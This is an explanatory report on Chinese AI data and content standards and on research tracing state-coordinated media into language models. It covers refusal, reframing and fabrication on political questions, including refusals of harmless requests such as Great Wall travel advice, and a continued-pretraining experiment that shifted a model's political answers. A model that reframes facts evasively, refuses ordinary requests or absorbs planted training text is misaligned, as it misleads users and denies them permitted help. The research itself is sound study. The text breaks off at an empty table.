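China's rules allow developers to train on foreign text. The 2023 draft required them to match domestic and foreign sources "reasonably", which CSET took as a requirement to include more foreign-language content. From 2024, the wording required developers to combine foreign data reasonably with domestic data only if they needed foreign data. A company could now comply without using any foreign text, but one that used a lot would have to add some domestic text. The data standard applies this requirement to each batch of training data, so a developer can't train on foreign text for months and add the Chinese text at the end.

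Neither standard sets a ratio of foreign to domestic data, so a corpus that was 70% English might pass or fail depending on what an inspector considers reasonable. The rule concerns where data comes from, not its language. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so Chinese-language text from Taiwan or Hong Kong counts as foreign, and a cautious developer could meet the requirement with English text from the mainland.

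Companies must screen English text too. The data standard requires them to assess each language they use and to build keyword lists and classifiers for it. If they translate text, they must check that the translation is as safe as the original. Strict compliance would make even the English part of a Chinese corpus differ from a Western one on forbidden subjects. It would take considerable work, however, because the English keywords would have to catch academic histories, court judgments and newspaper archives that discuss Chinese politics in many different ways. The developer would also lose a lot of well-written text by removing them all.

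### Questions a model must answer

The rules on a model's answers also affect training. The services standard recommends that companies build a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. Testers ask the model at least 300 of these questions, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is asked from this bank, or 15 out of 300. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator by having its model refuse every question on these subjects.

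The company can't let the chatbot answer freely either. In a separate test of at least 1,000 questions, 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks on a longer list. This list adds gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. The company therefore needs a model that gives acceptable answers to questions about China's political system. Deleting web pages does not produce such a model, so the company has to rely on post-training, where the rules are stricter. At least one reviewer must approve every example written to make the model safer.

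The data standard is also stricter about post-training data than about web text. After filtering, post-training data should contain no known forbidden material. A company that trains on another model's output must record which service and version produced it, and when. These records would show how much a Chinese model was trained on a Western model's output, but the standard does not require the company to publish them.

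### What gives a recommended standard its force

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), the State Administration for Market Regulation's catalog entry for the data standard, lists that standard as recommended. The services standard has the 5% test, the filtering and the mixing of sources in its main text. It puts the 4,000-item check, the keyword library and the question banks in an appendix "for reference". The 2024 document had listed all three as requirements. The data standard still has the 96% and 98% checks in its main text.

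However, a company that wants to launch a chatbot can hardly ignore a recommendation. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before the public launch of any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most general chatbots. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the 2024 document set the standard for this assessment. The services standard also supports filing and testing, according to its text. Pan and Xu cite CAC figures showing that 238 services completed the process in 2024.

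Companies may assess themselves or hire someone else. Under TC260's 2024 document, the report must include a separate finding for each provision, with evidence, and be signed by the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance. A company can admit that it does not meet a provision if it explains why, shows that another method works as well, or describes how it will comply later. The thresholds are thus closer to a starting point for discussion with the regulator than to automatic grounds for rejection, but the people who sign have a personal interest in the company passing.

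The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or a company's internal use of a model, and an American company that offers no service there does not have to file anything. A Chinese company that releases an open-weight model abroad has usually trained it for its domestic chatbot too, so foreign users receive a model whose training data went through the same screening. Developers could train a separate version for export, but they would have to pay for much of the training twice.

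### How much do companies actually filter?

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the services standard when competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. Under the provision on personal information, for example, inspectors are supposed to draw 4,000 random items from the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. The manual check for illegal and unhealthy content, by contrast, allows 160 failures. Ordinary web pages are full of names, so it is hard to see how any developer with a large corpus could pass without a very generous reading of "another legal basis".

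Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek are among the organizations that drafted the services standard. Its procedures may be close to what large developers already did, which would make compliance more plausible but would also mean that the rules changed their training data less than the text suggests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports, from an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor named among the drafters, that China's regulation of the most advanced AI relies mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

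The Carnegie Endowment, which Pan and Xu quote, reported that specialized CAC teams audited Chinese models, focusing strongly on their answers to politically sensitive questions. A regulator can ask a chatbot a few hundred questions in an afternoon but can't read trillions of words of training text. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to control the model's answers, through post-training or a product filter, than to remove every forbidden fact from its training data.

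The best evidence that enforcement has reached training data comes from a CAC campaign against the abuse of AI, which ran from April to July 2025. According to the regulator's account, translated by Pan and Xu, the Beijing developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for its web crawlers. The account also says that the security company 360 and another firm, DeepInsight, improved the software they use to block political and pornographic content. The CAC was describing its own success, and it didn't name the sources Baichuan gave up. But if the account is accurate, Baichuan was still using sources the CAC disliked almost two years after the Measures took effect.

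Enforcement has continued, but mostly against targets other than training data. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) mentions special enforcement actions against generative AI companies by the CAC's Shanghai office in late 2025. In September 2026, People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted what people make with AI, such as false news, vulgar content and impersonations of real people. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement intensified, and attributes this to rules for particular sectors and for labeling AI-generated content.

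AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covers a regulation on AI companions that took effect on July 15, 2026. Wagner and Lindblad (2026), in *AI Safety in China*, list a third version of TC260's general AI safety framework, from September 2026. Neither replaces the two standards on training data. A rule that took effect in November 2025 can only have influenced the newest models. Developers of older models would have worked from the 2024 document or, before that, from the Measures alone.

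Developers disclose little about political filtering. DeepSeek came closest to disclosing it in its 2024 technical report on the V2 model. The company wrote that it had filtered contentious content out of the pretraining text to reduce bias, including values shaped by particular regional cultures. It thought the filtering explained why V2 did relatively poorly on a set of moral questions that it associated with American values. So the company believed the filtering had affected the model's answers beyond Chinese politics. It did not mention the state's rules as a reason for the filtering. It also did not list the subjects it removed, so it is unclear whether the filter took out facts about events such as the 1989 crackdown or mainly opinions.

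## How does state-controlled text change a model, and does it reach Western models too?

The Chinese state shapes text before any developer collects it, by adding writing it approves of and removing or discouraging the rest. An American company that collects Chinese web pages therefore gets text affected by both practices. Researchers have traced some of this text from Chinese newspapers into a public corpus and, less directly, into the answers of American chatbots. The text seems to make Western models more like Chinese ones on Chinese politics.

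### What software learns from two encyclopedias

In 2021 the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia with software trained on Baidu Baike, its largest mainland rival. China blocks Chinese Wikipedia, whose volunteer writers have rejected proposals to follow Beijing's content rules. Baike has to follow those rules, which means, according to *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), that its editors register under their real names, their edits are reviewed before they appear, and some pages on national leaders and political events must cite state media.

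Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which the software calculates from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A researcher can then measure whether "democracy" is closer to favorable or unfavorable adjectives. The two encyclopedias produced very different associations for democracy, freedom, equality and collective action, and for people and events in Chinese history. The software had no instructions about politics, so the difference came from the text.

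The comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also have different authors. Many Chinese Wikipedia editors live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or overseas, and they would probably describe the Communist Party differently from mainland editors even if nobody censored either site. An embedding is also much simpler than a chatbot, which goes through post-training that could weaken or reverse what it learned from the text.

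### State wording in a shared corpus

The best measurements are of text that the state adds, because deleted text can't be counted. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies that trace such added text into models. They began with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that the state scripted or selected. One has 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed between 2012 and 2022 on orders from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

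For the first study, the team searched for this text in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus based on Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has 189.5 million documents. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state articles and calculated a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match, a low threshold that allows for the advertisements and other clutter on web pages. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them showed signs of copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

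About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was about the same for pages that mentioned soccer or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, on the team's companion website, shows that the highest rate was for pages that mentioned plenums of the party's Central Committee, the meetings at which leaders settle major policy.

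If 5% of a corpus is Chinese, as in Common Crawl, the matching pages make up only about 0.08% of it, and most of them share just some passages with a state article. But a model learns about party plenums mainly from pages that mention them, and almost a quarter of those pages in Chinese repeat the state's wording.

Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from a government or news site that the team could identify, compared with 7.6% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches include the state news agency Xinhua and the central government's portal, but also a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet probably accounts for more of the matches than newspapers printing the scripts. The text is therefore hard to remove. A Western developer who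 blocked every site on the team's list would lose about one Chinese page in 13 and still keep 88% of the matching pages.

The paper also compares state text with Wikipedia. The matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1 when Wikipedia pages are identified by web address. That exaggerates the gap, because the builders of CulturaX removed duplicates and may have kept another site's copy of a Wikipedia article instead of the original. When the team compared the text itself, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. It may be lower still in a finished training set, since developers often add Wikipedia separately.

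The 1.64% figure probably understates the state's influence on Chinese web text. It leaves out ordinary reports by state news agencies and articles that cautious editors toned down, and it can't include posts that censors deleted.

### What commercial models have memorized

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so in the second study the team looked for signs of state text by testing what the companies' models could recite. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

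Because official slogans are formulaic, the team tested whether a model could guess their endings without having trained on them. They counted how many different endings each ten-word opening had in a sample of CulturaX, and found only one for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6% of the state phrases. Many of the ordinary phrases were website disclaimers, such as a notice that reprinting an article does not mean endorsing it. The state phrases should therefore have been harder to guess.

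The team chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorized, so the 3% to 10% figure does not measure how much state media is in the models' training text. The test also does not measure the models' opinions, because a model can complete a memorized phrase from state media without expressing state media's views in its other answers.

### An experiment on one model

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers controlled what a model learned from, so it provides the best evidence that state text *causes* favorable answers. The team used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese in pretraining. They continued pretraining separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text:

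- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
- general web pages from CulturaX, without the pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They gave each copy the same short post-training in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer from a copy with no extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, the new answers would be judged more favorable about half the time.

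After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answers won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the model more favorable, but by less. The table paraphrases the model's answers to one question after training on 64,000 documents of each kind.

| Extra Chinese text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
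| General web pages | Yes, an autocratic state that the Communist Party leads |
| Unscripted news | No, a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

The most important difference here is between the effects of scripted and unscripted news. Both come from state-controlled newspapers and cover similar subjects, so the extra effect of the scripted articles is not just due to the model learning more Chinese. But the articles were matched only roughly, by topics as broad as local politics, so the scripted ones may still have covered more flattering events.

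Individual answers didn't always follow the overall pattern. When the team asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the model trained on scripted news praised them. The model trained on unscripted news also called them fair, but listed problems the original had not mentioned, including the government's influence on results. The model trained on general web pages called them fair and said China had a multi-party system, which is misleading at best.

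The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a commercial model. The scripted articles were the last Chinese text the model saw, and later text tends to have more influence. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text that could counteract them. The effect shrank when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a company's own post-training could weaken it further. But the team got the same overall result with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. State text can clearly shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift in ChatGPT or Claude is unknown.

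The effect also spread to other languages. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that it spread most to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the Simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers shifted too, but less. This difference suggested a test for commercial models, whose training the team could not control. If state text had influenced those models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

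### The same question in Chinese and English

For the fourth study, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time on 191 questions about other countries, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

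The team then used a longer list of questions and had AI models judge the answers. For questions about China, the Chinese answer won 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The AI judges could have the same slant as the models they were judging, but the results changed little when the team corrected them with a sample of human ratings.

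The fifth study repeated the test with 822 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and every model was again more favorable in Chinese. The team also found that when ChatGPT's Chinese-language users raised politics, half asked it to write something for them, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% wanted information or an opinion. Some of the favorable wording presumably ends up in documents that other people read.

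These two studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, since the team varied the language and kept the rest the same, but they don't show why. People may write more warmly about their own country, so Chinese text might favor China even without state interference. But for several models, the answers to Chinese questions were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, with no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. National pride wouldn't explain warmth towards North Korea's institutions, while state media that treats friendly governments kindly might. Still, ordinary Chinese opinion may lean the same way, partly because people have been reading state media for years, and no audit of a finished model can separate the influence of state media from that of ordinary opinion.

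The percentages also don't show how much more favorable the answers were. A win rate of 88% could come from large differences or from many small changes of wording.

### The same sentence in two scripts

Translating a question can slightly change its meaning. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the two scripts used to write Chinese. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people have had more freedom to write about politics, use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different characters and may draw on different parts of its training text.

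They first searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. They then tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They asked each model about more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and, for comparison, 491 random nouns. They repeated every question ten times in each script.

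ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwest China, differed sharply between Simplified and Traditional characters. In Simplified, it described their language, religion, farming, music and festivals, and ended with a sentence about "some tense relations" with the Han majority. In Traditional, it described surveillance, forced indoctrination in camps and international accusations, and called the government's policy genocide. The Simplified answer was misleading mostly because of what it left out, as one would expect from a model trained on censored text. The model had still learned about the camps, since it described them in Traditional characters.

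To measure this across thousands of answers, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles. As a check, they tested it on news articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the New York Times, and it labeled 91% of them correctly. When asked the questions in Chinese, four of the seven models (GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini and Llama 3.2) gave significantly more censored-style answers in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones. Llama also showed a difference on the random nouns, so its result may just reflect regional differences in writing. The classifier labeled almost none of the two Claude models' Simplified answers as censored-style, but it did label a substantial share of their Traditional answers that way.

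Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all seven models showed "censorship bias", their name for the effect of training on text that has been through state censorship. That seems too strong. They ran eight tests on each model, two of which counted any significant difference in refusal rates as evidence, even though most models refused *more* often in Traditional characters. The other six tests gave 42 results, of which 20 were positive. Chance alone would produce about two, so the scripts do make a difference, but several of the tests also found differences on the random nouns. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure of the cause without knowing what the models trained on.

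The two papers agree most on GPT-4o, which had the most positive results in Ahmed and colleagues' tests and a large language gap in Waight and colleagues' audit. They agree less on Claude. Claude Opus had the largest gap between Chinese and English in Waight and colleagues' audit, but in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, two newer Claude models produced almost no censored-style text in Simplified characters and a good deal of it in Traditional ones. The papers tested different Claude models and used different measures, and an answer can favor the government without resembling a Baike article.

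### Beyond China, and in newer models

If state media has this effect in China, other governments that control the press should produce it too. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Denmark. They asked about 134 political questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favorable than the English one. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or the local ones were slightly harsher.

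This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Denmark in other ways. They may be poorer, have less text online or use languages that models handle badly. The team's checks rule out some of these explanations. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, as it would have if models were just blander, and so kinder about every country, in less common languages. It still appeared when the team compared those languages with Spanish instead of English.

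A smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries suggests that official text can influence answers outside politics too. As with state media, the influence seemed to depend on whether a language was spoken mainly in one country. Official text on vaccines may well make answers more accurate, so government text does not necessarily cause errors.

The models in the original studies are now old, but the problem persisted when the team repeated several of the tests on models that were current when the paper came out. Companies have since released newer ones. *Model Audit* covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and uses several AI models as judges. All nine were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the test phrases from memory,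 and *Cross-National Audit* finds the same relationship with press freedom as before.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favorable to China even in English. It described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and the legal system as fundamentally fair. This test misses that favorability because it only compares a model's Chinese answers with its English ones. V4 Pro's result looks almost balanced, with the Chinese answer more favorable only 59% of the time.

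To compare models with each other, the team used a Bradley-Terry model, a method that also serves to rank chess players. In *Cross-Model Audit*, each combination of model and language is a player, and the more favorable of two answers wins. Each player gets a strength, and the chance that player A beats player B is:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

V4 Pro ranked as the most favorable to China in both languages. Its odds were about 40 times those of the average model, so in a comparison with an average model it would give the more favorable answer about 98% of the time (40/41). One of the two judges was an older DeepSeek model, but the other was American. The team left out questions that a model refused to answer, which removed more than a fifth of V4 Pro's questions.

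### How much closer do Western models get?

Asking a Western model about Chinese politics in Chinese brings its answers closer to a Chinese model's, but a large gap remains. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more favorable answer to 99% of the questions in both Chinese and English. Pan and Xu found that the language of a question mattered less than whether the model came from China. Western developers can collect many of the same Chinese pages, so web text alone probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. Chinese models may train on a larger share of Chinese text, but post-training under the state's content rules is a more likely explanation for the official slogans in V4 Pro's *English* answers.

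The shared text can make one model a less reliable check on another. If someone asks a Chinese model and an American one about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, and both describe music and festivals and mention only vague tensions, their agreement may come from the same state-approved wording on thousands of web pages. The American model's answer then adds little, even though its developer has no duty to the Chinese censors. Asking the American model in English would be a better check, but an imperfect one, since scripted news also shifted Llama's English answers somewhat.

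This kind of false agreement should occur mostly on subjects where the state scripts or censors much of what people write. A page about soccer was no more likely than the average Chinese page to match state text, and none of these studies tested whether state media changes a model's errors in mathematics, code or science. State media probably has little effect on how similar Chinese and Western models are for most of what people ask a chatbot.

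Western developers could reduce the effect. The easiest fix would be to translate every Chinese question into English before the model answers, but this would mainly hide the effect, removing the gap between languages while leaving the state's text in the model. Removing that text from the training data would be more thorough, but developers would have to search for the wording itself, because so much of it is on unrelated commercial sites. *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers in Good Authority, calls for more transparency about training data, which would at least let outsiders measure how much state text a commercial model had learned from.

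The amount of state-controlled text in training data may well grow. State news outlets often publish without a paywall, while independent publishers such as the New York Times have sued to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. Each independent publisher that withdraws leaves state media with a larger share of the news that developers can collect for free. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on Western models has so far been an unintended side effect of propaganda written for people, but their results give governments a reason to start writing text to influence models.

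## How differently do Chinese and Western models answer political questions?

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than Western models do, and some also get more answers wrong. The size of the gap depends heavily on the company, the language of the question and the subject. Chinese models may also be replacing open refusals with fluent answers that repeat the government's position, which is harder for users to notice than a refusal. Some American models will write a protest flyer against any leader, while others refuse when the leader is Xi Jinping.

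### 145 questions about China

Most later studies start from a comparison by the political scientists Pan and Xu, who tested four Chinese and five American models. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, using three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Most of the questions ask for information about a person, an event or a law.

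The researchers held 100 conversations with nearly every model and asked each question once per conversation, in random order. They measured how often each model refused, how many characters it wrote, and how often its answer was "completely inaccurate", meaning it failed to give the key facts. An answer about the reporter Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. The table shows the refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

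| Model | Origin | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 | United States | 2023 | 0 to 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

Pan and Xu chose their questions largely because censors care about the subjects, so these rates would be much too high for political questions in general. Baichuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders or historical events. Models occasionally refused harmless requests. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

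The accuracy results are more mixed. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, and Ernie Bot's rate was about 12 percentage points above GPT-3.5's. But Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. Baichuan had fewer chances to be wrong, since it refused most questions. Small differences between models also mean little, because the automated grading agreed with human judges only 83% of the time.

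Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into three types. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. When they asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the important part. One model described Chinese internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and said the government manages the internet according to law. In a fabrication, the model invents something. One described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

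Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average, but the supplement to Pan and Xu shows that most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, which averaged about 980 characters per answer. GPT-4 averaged fewer than 400, about the same as DeepSeek. This makes the gap in length weaker evidence of a general difference between Chinese and Western models. Comparing each model's answers across question sets is more informative. DeepSeek averaged about 590 characters on the 30 questions that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive and about 400 across all 145, nearly a third less. GPT-4o's answers were about 12% shorter across the full set.

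### Do the rules explain the gap?

Chinese models might refuse more often for reasons unrelated to state content rules. They may have learned from different text, serve different customers or be worse overall. Pan and Xu tested these explanations in three ways.

The researchers first compared answers in different languages. If Chinese and Western models differed only because of censored Chinese text, they should behave much alike when asked in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and Western models. This does not fully rule out the training text as a cause, because Chinese developers are supposed to screen their English text as well, so a Chinese model could have the same gaps in both languages.

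Pan and Xu also found that the gap between the Chinese and American models was considerably smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, which cover subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. General caution or poor engineering would presumably have affected these questions too. But Pan and Xu had confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on each of the 30 subjects. Chinese models therefore had more Chinese text on these subjects to learn from, which would also have narrowed the gap.

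The researchers also found that the ChatGLM version they tested, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused much less than the other three Chinese models. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its university origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

Pan and Xu call their study observational, because nobody can see what the same companies would have built without the regulations. Seven of the nine models also date from 2023. Still, regulation seems the most likely cause of the open refusals, because Western models with access to much of the same Chinese text almost never refused these questions.

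A newer experiment better tests whether Chinese models are just cautious about politics in general. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models versions of the same political request that differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China, which general caution would not explain.

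The team also varied whether a request would help people organize and whether it supported or opposed the government. Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests that would help people organize, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar priority among China's human censors, who left much criticism online and concentrated on posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective and also refused some criticism that would not help anyone organize.

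Quoting a single refusal rate for each country can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues compared overall refusal rates, the gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included. Pan and Xu's results show why, since the refusal rates of two Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, differed sixfold.

### What newer audits found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is a US government body that tests AI models. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models did. But the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for one of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, and 2% to 3% for the American models.

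CAISI later used a larger set of questions to test Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, similar to the most censored DeepSeek model. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so someone testing only in English could easily conclude that Kimi had little political slant.

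CAISI has a stake in the comparison. It is part of the US Commerce Department, and its announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its political results still point in the same direction as the academic ones, but they stop in 2025. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards. *Cross-Model Audit*, the later comparison on the companion website to Waight and colleagues' study, provides the political evidence on V4 Pro, which it ranked as the most favorable to China.

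The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government, tested models with photographs instead of written questions. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed four Chinese and two American models 160 images on 12 sensitive topics and asked them to explain what each one meant. They ran two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Zhipu's GLM 4.5V, on an Asian service tied to the developer and also on an American provider's servers.

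Both models answered far more prompts on the American servers than on their developers' services. Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's international service. On the American servers, it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. GLM refused nearly every image related to the Tiananmen Square massacre on its developer's service but answered almost everything on the American one. Most of GLM's refusals therefore came from a filter around the model, while some of Qwen's appear to come from the model itself, so a foreign company that ran Qwen on its own servers would still encounter some refusals.

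Alibaba's filter also blocked 15% of a control set made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to describe Tiananmen without words such as "crackdown". Ernie, GLM and Qwen often wrote about order and unity. Ryan and colleagues told each model its own name and developer, which may have exaggerated the effect by encouraging it to answer as the company's official product. ChatGPT also used a lot of cautious language, while Google's Gemini was the most open of the models tested.

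### From refusing to reframing

Researchers who only count refusals would score a fluent answer as a success even if it called Xinjiang's detention camps vocational training centers. Unlike a refusal, such an answer gives the user no sign that something is missing.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal and reframing separately in nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. The study used 200 images and collected 21,708 responses. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged whether each response advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject. On a sample of 200 responses, their labels matched the majority view of three human experts 89% of the time.

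Refusals fell and state-aligned framing, which presents subjects the Chinese government's way, rose over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models as a group used this framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the two Western models, depending on the judge. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such framing in every model, including the Western ones, which would turn a 10% chance into a 25% chance. The framing was most common, at 36.5%, when researchers showed no picture and asked the model to introduce a subject by name.

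The trend within Qwen is hard to interpret because the four generations differ in size and design as well as in training, and all are small models. Yang and colleagues found that the framing depends on whether a model recognizes what is in the picture. A newer model may recognize more of the photographs, so it could repeat the official account more often even if its political training had not changed.

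Other studies support the point that counting refusals misses a lot. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models and judged that Qwen framed 94% of its answers the Communist Party's way and DeepSeek 78%. Liu and colleagues found that evasive replies, which change the subject instead of openly declining, made up 23% of responses in Chinese and 2% in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, also found both outright refusal and evasion.

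None of these studies tested several generations of models from several companies on the same written questions, so the evidence for a shift is mostly about Alibaba's models. But Chinese standards limit refusals of questions about the political system, which gives every Chinese company a reason to make the same shift.

The shift from refusals to answers has some benefit for people who ask both a Chinese and a Western model. Two conflicting accounts of Xinjiang are more informative than one account and one refusal, because the user can see exactly where they differ and look it up. Someone who uses only the Chinese model no longer gets a refusal, which would have warned them that the topic is restricted.

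### Questions about other countries

Chinese censorship rules mostly concern China, but they also seem to affect what models say about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, reports an experiment with four Chinese models. The researcher asked the same 40 questions, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of political opponents, about 36 countries and treated Taiwan separately. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced material about the country asked about.

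Kimi K2.5, for instance, began an answer about Australia's view of the international order with one sentence on Australia, then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. A score of 2 or 3 means that discussion of China replaced a substantial part of the answer. The table shows how often each model received those scores on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Chinese |
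|---|---|---|
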